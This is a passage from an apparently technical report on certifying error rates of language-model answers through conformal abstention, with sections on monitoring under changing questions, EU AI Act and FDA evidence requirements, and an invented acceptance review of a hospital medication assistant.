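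The error limit is only as reliable as the grading of the answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) compared three automatic graders with manual checks of 100 answers, many of them long. A word-overlap score misgraded 45 answers, a simpler version of it misgraded 13, and a language model with a tuned threshold misgraded 4. They allow for such mistakes by adding up to five percentage points to the measured error rate. An addition that large is tolerable for a limit of 20%, but it makes a limit of 1% impossible to demonstrate.

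*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that keeps sampling until it has identified the language model's most frequent answer, or refuses if its budget is too small. In its strict form, the rule limits the chance of returning any other answer. This guarantee does not cover correctness, so if the most frequent answer is a wrong dose, the rule will return that dose under the same guarantee.

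### Conformal abstention and risk control

Conformal methods give guarantees without assuming anything about how scores or errors are distributed. They usually need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the graded questions and the new one is equally likely.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply this to abstention. Their system samples several answers, has the language model judge how many agree, and uses the count as the score. If E of the n calibration questions would get a wrong answer at a certain cut-off, they choose the lowest cut-off for which:

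(E + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 questions and α = 5%, E can be at most nine. The 5% limit applies to the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, and abstentions count as harmless. If the system answers only 40 of the 199 questions and gets nine wrong, it meets the limit with a selective error of 22.5%. A pharmacy that read the limit as the error rate among released doses would then badly underestimate that rate.

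The formula's guarantee also holds only on average over many calibration sets, so it is weaker for any particular one. An average error rate of 5% implies only that the chance of an error rate of 50% or more is at most 10%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test stricter versions that hold with a stated confidence. The binomial test at 95% confidence would allow at most four wrong answers among the same 199 questions.

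The simple formula works because raising the cut-off can only remove wrong answers from the total. Selective error has no such property, since raising the cut-off also removes correct answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) handles this by turning selective error into an ordinary average. Each question contributes:

Z = A × (L − α)

For each question, Z = A(L − α), where A is 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it abstains, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The selective error is at most α exactly when the average of Z is at most zero. If α is 0.05, the four errors among the 200 answers above the cut-off of 0.90 contribute 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 and the 196 correct answers contribute 196 × (−0.05) = −9.8, so the total is −6. The developer can then test whether the true average of Z is below zero.

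The payoff in the earlier release rule equals −Z when the threshold is 1 − α. But that rule applies to each answer separately, while a limit on selective error applies to all released answers together. A 5% limit lets the system release some answers with only an 80% chance of being right, as long as it also releases enough answers that are almost certain to be right.

### How many cases rare errors require

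If none of m released answers is wrong, the binomial formula reduces to (1 − α)^m. This has to be at most δ, so the smallest possible number is:

m = log(δ) / log(1 − α), rounded up

| Limit on selective error | Released answers without a mistake, at 95% confidence | Questions needed at 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 100,000 |

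If the developer fixes the cut-off in advance, pharmacists need to grade only the released answers. Searching over 20 cut-offs, with δ divided equally among them, raises the first figure from 299 to 597.

If the system makes one mistake, the test requires 473 answers instead of 299, and two mistakes raise the requirement to 628. A system whose true error rate is only slightly below the limit will usually fail the test. Even with a true error rate of 0.5%, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row is only 22%. For an 80% chance, the true rate would have to be about 0.075%, far below the 1% that the test can establish.

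Even at the strictest row's error rate of 0.01%, a hospital group that releases 1,000 answers a day would release about 37 wrong ones a year, and these could harm patients.

### When the limit forces the system to abstain

Before grading thousands of answers, a developer can check whether the limit is realistic. Kotte derives the least that any system must abstain from its error rate μ when it answers everything. Let c be the coverage. Wrong answers are either among those the system releases, where they make up at most αc of all questions, or among those it withholds, where they make up at most 1 − c. Therefore:

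μ ≤ αc + (1 − c)

Solving for c gives c ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 − α), so:

abstention = 1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte's example is a 72-billion-parameter model that finds names in news text with an average error of 24%. At a limit of 10%, it must abstain on at least 0.14 / 0.90 = 15.6% of the texts. If answers are either right or wrong, a system can reach this minimum only if every answer it withholds is wrong. Out of 100 answers, it would withhold 15.6 of the 24 wrong ones, so 8.4 of the 84.4 it releases would be wrong, or 10%. Real systems have to abstain more because their scores rank some correct answers low. For the pharmacy example in which best-of-N gets 67% of questions right, a 5% limit means abstaining on at least 29%.

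This condition ruled out most of the 716 configurations Kotte tested. Each combined one of six language models, one of eight datasets, a confidence score and an error limit between 5% and 20%. Three ways of computing the upper bound on the error found a passing cut-off in 51, 72 and 80 configurations, or at most 11%. On the main test data, the error stayed within the limit for every passing cut-off. Extracting data into a fixed format, which had an average error of 3%, passed easily. A set of questions people had typed into Google, which had an average error of 80%, never passed under the main procedure.

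The method that succeeded in 80 configurations works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each graded answer that the error will be below α. If r is the error on the next answer and κ the size of the bet, the stake becomes:

new stake = old stake × (1 + κ(α − r))

If the true error rate is α or higher, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 10%, a stake of 10 is therefore good evidence that the error is below α. This method suits errors that come in degrees, such as a list with two of five names missing. For answers that are either right or wrong, the binomial test did better in Balaji's comparison than a different version of the betting method.

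### Why a rare certificate can be wrong

With few graded answers, most attempts to get a certificate, meaning a cut-off that has passed the test, fail. Balaji works out an example in which α and δ are both 10% and the search divides δ among 20 cut-offs, so each has to pass at 0.5%. To pass, a cut-off needs at least 51 released answers if none are wrong, and about 195 if 5% are wrong.

One model had 74 graded problems and answered about seven of them wrong. Its limit was set equal to its own error rate, about 9%. Certification required the signal to rank 58 correct answers above all seven wrong ones, which was unlikely with an AUROC near 0.6.

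Difficulty in getting a certificate also affects how far one can trust it. The guarantee says that the whole procedure breaks the limit with probability at most δ, and an attempt that ends without a certificate counts as keeping it. The chance that a certificate is wrong, given that the developer got one, can therefore be as high as:

P(wrong | issued) ≤ δ / P(issued)

Suppose δ is 10% and the procedure issues a certificate for only 5% of possible calibration sets. All of those certificates could be wrong, and the procedure would still meet its guarantee. This can happen when the signal is too weak to meet the limit, because the only calibration sets that pass are those that have unusually few errors by chance.

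Balaji simulated this with known error rates. With an AUROC of 0.76, 78 graded problems and a limit of 11% (half the model's 22% error rate), the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of 20,000 draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. With an AUROC of 0.82, 154 problems and a limit of 12%, it issued certificates in 56% of draws, and 0.3% were wrong. When a certificate was wrong, the true error rate typically exceeded the limit by 4% to 12% of the limit, so with an 11% limit the true rate might be 12%.

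On the real mathematics problems, 15 of the 21 pairings of model and signal got a certificate in at most 10% of draws when the limit was three quarters of the model's error rate. Since δ was also 10%, the guarantee gave no assurance about any certificate in those pairings. A developer should therefore estimate the chance of getting a certificate before paying for grades. Balaji does this by simulating scores with the AUROC and error rate seen in training data. In such a simulation, with an error rate of 16% and a limit of 12%, a signal with an AUROC of 0.76 usually got a certificate with about 200 graded problems and covered half of the answers with about 500. With an AUROC of 0.66, coverage stayed below half even with 3,000 problems.

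### Certificates and best-of-N

Because selection inflates the winner's score, a cut-off that the developer has tested on single answers need not hold for best-of-N. Balaji measured the damage on two models by setting cut-offs on single solutions and applying them to the best of up to 32. For four pairings of model and signal, these are the error rates among accepted answers, as a multiple of the limit:

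| Model and signal | Single answers | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe of internal states | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe of internal states | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The usual summary, which counts every draw, would have hidden the problem. By that count, the observed error exceeded the limit in at most 5.6% of draws, well below δ, because most draws produced no certificate and released nothing.

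Testing the cut-off on best-of-N winners makes the guarantee valid again, but at N = 32 average coverage fell to 0.005 or below in three of the four pairings, so the system released at most one answer in 200. In the fourth, coverage rose from 0.09 to 0.22 because best-of-N had made that model accurate enough to meet its error limit comfortably. The calibration sets had only 74 and 122 problems, so a larger set could give better coverage. The pharmacy should still expect a valid best-of-N cut-off to release fewer answers than one wrongly carried over from single answers.

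### When the questions change

An error guarantee covers only the population of questions used to set the cut-off. Balaji applied cut-offs set on school mathematics to science, common-sense and logic questions, in 72 combinations of model, question set and signal. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 combinations where the model's overall error rate on the new questions was above the limit, and in none of the other 27. Typically, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers to the new questions, so the cut-off barely lowered it.

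Kotte found the same with larger models, applying cut-offs set on news text to social media posts and Wikipedia, and cut-offs set on trivia to questions people had typed into Google. The error among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. The other two met the limit only because they released almost no answers. The models' average error on the new material was between 40% and 84%, so any system that met the limit would have had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of it, depending on the transfer.

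Both studies suggest a simple first check. Before using the assistant on a new kind of question, the pharmacy can grade a random sample of the assistant's answers to such questions without applying the cut-off. If the error rate is clearly higher than on the old questions, the certificate probably no longer holds.

A cut-off can miss its error target even when the scores remain perfectly calibrated. Suppose the verifier gives every answer a 98%, 80% or 50% probability of being correct, these probabilities are accurate, and answers at 80% or above are accepted. If 80% of answers fall in the top group, 15% in the middle and 5% at the bottom, 4.8% of accepted answers are wrong. If the questions get harder and the shares become 40%, 40% and 20%, the figure rises to 11%. The 80% answers are as reliable as before, but there are fewer 98% answers to offset them. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*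 (2026) proves more generally that the best cut-off depends on the mix of questions, even if the scores stay calibrated.

### What monitoring can and cannot repair

One way to handle changing questions is to keep grading answers after deployment and move the cut-off when errors rise. But if the pharmacy recalculates a 95% limit every week and lowers the cut-off whenever the limit looks good, it will eventually lower it because a sample happened to contain few errors. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) accounts for repeated checking by adding a margin large enough for the limit to hold at all checks simultaneously. It still assumes that the questions come from one unchanging population.

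*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses a language model that keeps learning inside one regulated organisation. The method runs a separate betting test for each cut-off and releases answers only at cut-offs that have passed their test. After N released answers, the selective error may exceed α by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so the guarantee is weakest at the start. The guarantee requires errors to become rarer as the score rises.

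Which answers get feedback matters a great deal. Kotte ran a monitor on the same 16 transfers and gave it feedback on whether each answer was right, including those the system withheld. The monitor released answers only at cut-offs already shown to have a low enough error, and none of the 16 runs exceeded the error limit. On material where the limit was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of the answers.

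With feedback on released answers only, no method can guarantee a limit on the error rate among those answers if the questions can change arbitrarily. If the questions change just before the first release and that answer is wrong, the error rate is 100%, and the system had no information that could have predicted the error. Only a system that never releases an answer avoids this risk. This is the worst case, and methods that learn from released answers can do well when change is gradual. Kotte also tried one such method on the 16 transfers, and it failed on 14. However, the method's published update rule lowers the cut-off after an error, which releases more answers, so the result is weak evidence against adaptive methods in general.

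*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that learns from users' ratings. It tries out 1,000 cut-offs and uses each rating to assess many of them. For example, a thumbs-down on an answer with a score of 0.8 counts against every cut-off up to 0.8, because each would have released the same wrong answer. The long-run average of the selective error approaches the limit. In a simulated conversation with a limit of 10%, the selective error was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention.

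The average error rate again hides differences between easy and hard questions. When Lee and colleagues mixed the two under a 10% limit, the error rate stayed at 5% to 7% on the easy set and 16% to 21% on the hard one. When hard questions made up a steady 80% of the mix, the overall rate was 13% to 14%. Their method also depends on users recognising wrong answers, and a nurse who could reliably spot a wrong dose would need the assistant less.

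The pharmacy can check withheld answers with little extra work, because a pharmacist works out the dose anyway when the assistant abstains. If the pharmacy also audits a random sample of released answers, it can estimate the error rate in both groups without bias.

However, audits are slow to detect small changes. Suppose the limit is 1%, the true rate rises to 2%, and pharmacists audit 50 released answers a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, they would need to audit about 900 answers, which would take 18 weeks. If the assistant releases 200 answers a day, it will have released about 500 wrong ones by then. When the pharmacy knows that a change is coming, such as a new children's ward, it is safer to withhold the assistant's answers to the affected questions until pharmacists have graded enough of them to set a new cut-off.

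## What safety-critical use and regulation require as evidence

A tested cut-off limits the share of released answers that are wrong. Before allowing the pharmacy's assistant on the wards, a hospital or regulator also needs to know which patients the test covered, how much harm the remaining errors could do, and what happens when the supplier changes the model. None of the EU rules discussed below mentions reward scores, so a developer may use their spread but has to show that the complete system is safe enough.

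### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Act would class the pharmacy's assistant as high-risk if a company sold it as a medical device that an outside body has to assess first.

Those requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AI systems covered by the EU's medical device rules now have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). That is a year after the last of the Act's rules had been due to apply. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring.

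An assistant on the market by August 2028 has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The AI Act's rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. A pending proposal would move the devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements apply only if the Commission adopts a further act applying them (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules, and it wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices instead (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării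 și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). Neither step has changed the law so far, and the ordinary device rules apply throughout.

### Accuracy, information and oversight under the Act

The four most relevant articles in the European Commission's online edition of the Act are *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 13* on information for the organisations that use the system, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 15* on accuracy.

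Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The article gives no numbers. For the pharmacy, a suitable threshold might be that at most 1% of released doses are wrong, at 95% confidence. A standard deviation below 0.5 would also be a threshold, but meeting it would not show whether the system suits its purpose.

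The remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to Springlex's annotated copy, *Article 9 Risk management system*. An error rate covers only the probability. The developer also has to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to describe known circumstances that could change this accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. For example, if the assistant is less accurate on newly approved drugs, the instructions should state this.

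None of the four articles mentions calibration, and none requires the system to show an uncertainty for each answer. The closest provision is in Article 13, which requires information that helps users interpret the output, where applicable. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be correct, and a company would have trouble writing correct instructions for a system that displays "95% sure" on answers that are right 80% of the time. In practice, then, a developer who chooses to show probabilities needs to calibrate them.

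### The FDA's draft guidance and repeatability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what a company should submit for approval of a device that uses AI. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still marked the draft "Not for implementation" in July 2026.

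The FDA draft recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates and separate results for important patient groups. Its examples of metrics include AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, but not calibration error. It suggests that a device's public summary describe the statistical confidence and uncertainty of predictions "as applicable". The draft also says developers should set the study plan and success criteria before the test, and keep the test data away from the people who build the model. For clinical validation, it suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

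The draft also asks companies to describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, the best available truth for grading the device. If clinicians set that standard, the company should report how much the clinicians disagree. Pharmacists can disagree about whether a dose is acceptable, so the pharmacy's developer should have more than one pharmacist grade each answer.

The draft describes precision studies, which repeat a measurement on the same patient and report the standard deviation of the device's output. The spread of scores across eight candidate answers is not equivalent, because the assistant's output is only the answer it returns. A repeatability study would run the complete best-of-eight procedure, say, ten times per question and count how often the returned dose changes. Even then, a device can give the same wrong result every time, and a precision study would not reveal this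 because, as the FDA points out, it does not measure the reference standard.

For these studies, the draft also recommends the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It suits a probability score, the draft's own example, but not a preference-trained reward score, because adding 10 to each of Prompt A's scores would lower their coefficient of variation from 6% to 1% without changing any of the preferences.

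The FDA's final guidance, dated 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*), allows a company to submit a predetermined change control plan for later changes with its application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Such a plan could include a move from 8 to 16 answers per question, together with the test that the new version has to pass.

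A separate FDA draft, also from January 2025, covers AI evidence that companies submit about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It would therefore not apply to the pharmacy's assistant, but its central idea is still useful. Under the draft, a model's risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model's output and how serious a wrong decision would be. A score that is the only reason for releasing a dose therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that only decides which dose a pharmacist checks first.

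### Numerical failure targets in engineering

The EU and FDA texts leave the acceptable error rate to the developer and the reviewers. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numbers. It applies to functions such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high. Its 2010 edition defines four safety integrity levels (SIL):

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in more frequent use |
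|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level based on the risk the function has to reduce. They must meet the level's numerical target and also develop and check the software as the standard prescribes. These methods are meant to control design mistakes, rather than relying only on a measured failure rate.

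Suppose that the pharmacy's assistant releases 180 answers a day and that one in 2,000 contains a dangerous dose, an error rate that would be excellent for a language model. It would still release one dangerous answer every 11 days, or about 0.004 per hour. That is nearly 400 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level for automatic safety functions in IEC 61508. The comparison is rough, since the standard was not written for drug advice and a nurse may notice the mistake.

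### What a raw spread leaves out

Suppose that the developer submits only the standard deviation of the eight reward scores for each question. The reviewers would find little in it that they could use:

| What reviewers need | Evidence that could provide it | What a standard deviation of 1.78 provides |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate to compare with a limit fixed in advance | Graded answers from the complete system | A number in reward units |
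| Acceptable risk for each hazard | Separate counts of overdoses, missed interactions and other errors | Nothing about the type of error |
| Performance for a defined population | Results by ward, drug and patient group | A value for one prompt |
| Consistent performance over time | A new test after each relevant change | A value that depends on both models, the prompt and the sampling settings |

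The spread of reward scores does not measure how severe an error would be, which is an especially serious limitation in medicine. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take low-dose methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. The answers "10 mg weekly" and "10 mg daily" differ by one word, and a reward model trained on general preferences might score them 2.2 and 2.1. The spread would be narrow even though the second answer could be fatal.

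Even a reward model that detected the error might not penalise it in proportion to the harm. It might deduct as many points for a misspelled drug name as for the daily dose. A developer could train a reward model on dosing errors weighted by severity, but would still have to test it on graded answers.

### Using an uncalibrated signal for referral

These objections apply when the spread decides which answers go out unchecked. An uncalibrated spread can still be useful for ordering cases. If a pharmacist checks every answer before it reaches the ward, the assistant could put the answers with the widest spread at the top of the queue or send them to a second pharmacist. If the spread turns out to be worthless, the pharmacy loses some time but still checks every answer.

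This protection depends on keeping the basic check for every answer. Suppose pharmacists catch 90% of wrong doses with a full check and 50% with a quick glance. If answers with wide spreads get an extra check on top of the full one, the number of missed errors can only fall. But busy pharmacists may start to only glance at answers with narrow spreads. If 40 of those answers are wrong, they would miss 20 instead of 4. The pharmacy is then relying on the spread for safety, and needs the same evidence that automatic release would require.

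Studies of medical images show that referring the most uncertain cases for further inspection can work. In *Leveraging Uncertainty Information from Deep Neural Networks for Disease Detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They ran each network repeatedly on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its predictions varied. The system then referred the cases with the most uncertain predictions. Depending on the network and the dataset, it had to refer between 0% and 20% of cases to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the rest, the levels that Britain's National Health Service recommends. But whether the uncertainty also rose for unfamiliar images depended on the task.

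The repeated predictions in that study were probabilities of disease, so their variation was about the diagnosis, whereas reward scores may vary because of style. The result therefore supports sampling-based referral in general more than it supports using the spread of reward scores.

Another approach is to learn from past cases when to refer a case to clinicians. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses an existing diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to use the model's opinion or the clinicians'. On data from a British breast-screening programme, the system reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false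 positives by 5% to 15%, but only with three of five commercial models.

That method uses cases with known diagnoses to find the score ranges in which clinicians do better than the model, so it does not have to assume that the model's confidence is accurate. The pharmacy could do the same with the mean and spread of reward scores if it has enough graded answers and records of pharmacists' decisions.

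### When people rely on a displayed confidence

A human check provides less protection if the person sees the assistant's answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong on purpose. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

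| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that pharmacists will catch as many errors after seeing the assistant's dose as they would without it.

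Showing a model's confidence can change how much people rely on its answers. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level, with help from a model. When they saw the model's confidence, they followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their decisions did not become more accurate, partly because the cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. Misleading confidence would presumably also influence people, but in the wrong direction. If a narrow spread is displayed as "high confidence", a pharmacist may check an answer less closely even when all eight samples share a mistake.

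Telling users that an answer is uncertain can also help them. In the experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Participants agreed less often with AI answers that began with a first-person expression of doubt, and their own answers became more accurate, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The wording therefore needs testing with the system's intended users.

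Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, interpret it correctly and override it. It doesn't prohibit displaying confidence. The FDA draft warns that poorly designed explanations and visualisations can significantly mislead users, and recommends testing them. It also says that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A label such as "check carefully if the spread is wide" would therefore be a weak safeguard.

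### An acceptance review

An invented review shows how the demands fit together. A company wants a group of three hospitals to let its assistant answer nurses' medication questions without a pharmacist. Its first claim is that the assistant is reliable because it releases an answer only when the score spread is narrow. The reviewers send this back, because no test result could confirm or refute it. The company replaces it with a claim about a defined population:

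- The questions come from nurses on general wards and concern adult doses of drugs on the hospitals' list.
- At most 1% of released answers are wrong, at 95% confidence.
- At most 0.1% of released answers contain an error that could cause serious harm, at 95% confidence.

The assistant now combines the mean score, the spread and answer agreement into a calibrated probability, instead of using the spread alone. The company set the cut-off using separate questions. The evidence file records the versions of both models, the prompt, the temperature and N. It also contains 10,000 new questions from the three hospitals, with answers. Two pharmacists graded the answers without seeing the scores, and a third settled disagreements.

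| | Answers | Wrong | Could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 6,000 | 42 (0.7%) | 3 (0.05%) |
| Referred to a pharmacist | 4,000 | 358 (9%) | 21 (0.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 24 (0.24%) |

The signal is clearly useful, since the assistant left 42 wrong answers among those released, while referring 4,000 questions at random would have left about 240. The 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 0.9%, which supports the claim of at most 1%. But the third pharmacist had accepted nine released answers that one of the first two had marked wrong. If those nine count as errors, the upper limit rises to 1.07% and the data no longer support the claim. The reviewers ask the company to report both figures.

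The claim about serious harm fails. The observed rate of three errors in 6,000 is below the permitted maximum, but its upper confidence limit, 0.13%, is above it. All three answers gave a daily dose of a drug that patients should take weekly. In each case, all eight samples made the same mistake and their reward scores were close together, so a rule that releases answers with a narrow spread would also have released these.

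The company proposes to refer every question about weekly drugs and to remove those questions from the results. This would leave 5,700 released answers, none with a serious error, and an upper limit of 0.05% on the serious error rate. The reviewers accept the new rule but not the calculation, because the company chose the exclusion after seeing where the errors were. It has to test the new version on fresh questions. To pass, it needs at least 2,995 released answers with no serious errors among them, which would take about 5,250 questions if the assistant releases 57% of its answers. If the true rate of serious errors is now 0.02%, the company has only a 55% chance of passing with the minimum number, so a larger test would be sensible.

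The reviewers also look at the referral load. The hospitals expect 300 questions a day, of which the assistant would refer 120. At five minutes per question, answering them would take pharmacists ten hours a day, compared with 25 hours for all 300. But half of the questions come during a two-hour morning round. The assistant would refer 60 of these, and two pharmacists can answer only 48 in that time, so 12 would be left unanswered. The hospitals therefore need a third pharmacist in the morning. Without one, there would be pressure to lower the cut-off.

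The review then sets conditions for any future release without a pharmacist. Any change to the language model, reward model, prompt, temperature, N or cut-off requires a new test before use, as does a new type of ward. The company must use a fixed version of any model it rents, because an update by the supplier could invalidate the evidence unnoticed. Questions about children go directly to a pharmacist, and the software takes the patient's age from the medical record so that this rule does not depend on the language model.

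Pharmacists would also audit 100 randomly chosen released answers each week. Four or more errors would suspend automatic release. With a true error rate of 0.7%, this would happen by chance about once every three and a half years. If the rate rose to 3%, the audits would trigger a suspension in about three weeks on average.

The assistant may not release answers on its own until it passes the new test. Until then, it may draft answers for pharmacists, who must work out the dose before they see the draft. The pharmacy may use the score spread to decide which drafts get a second check, but the screen does not show the spread as a measure of confidence, and a narrow spread does not shorten the first check.
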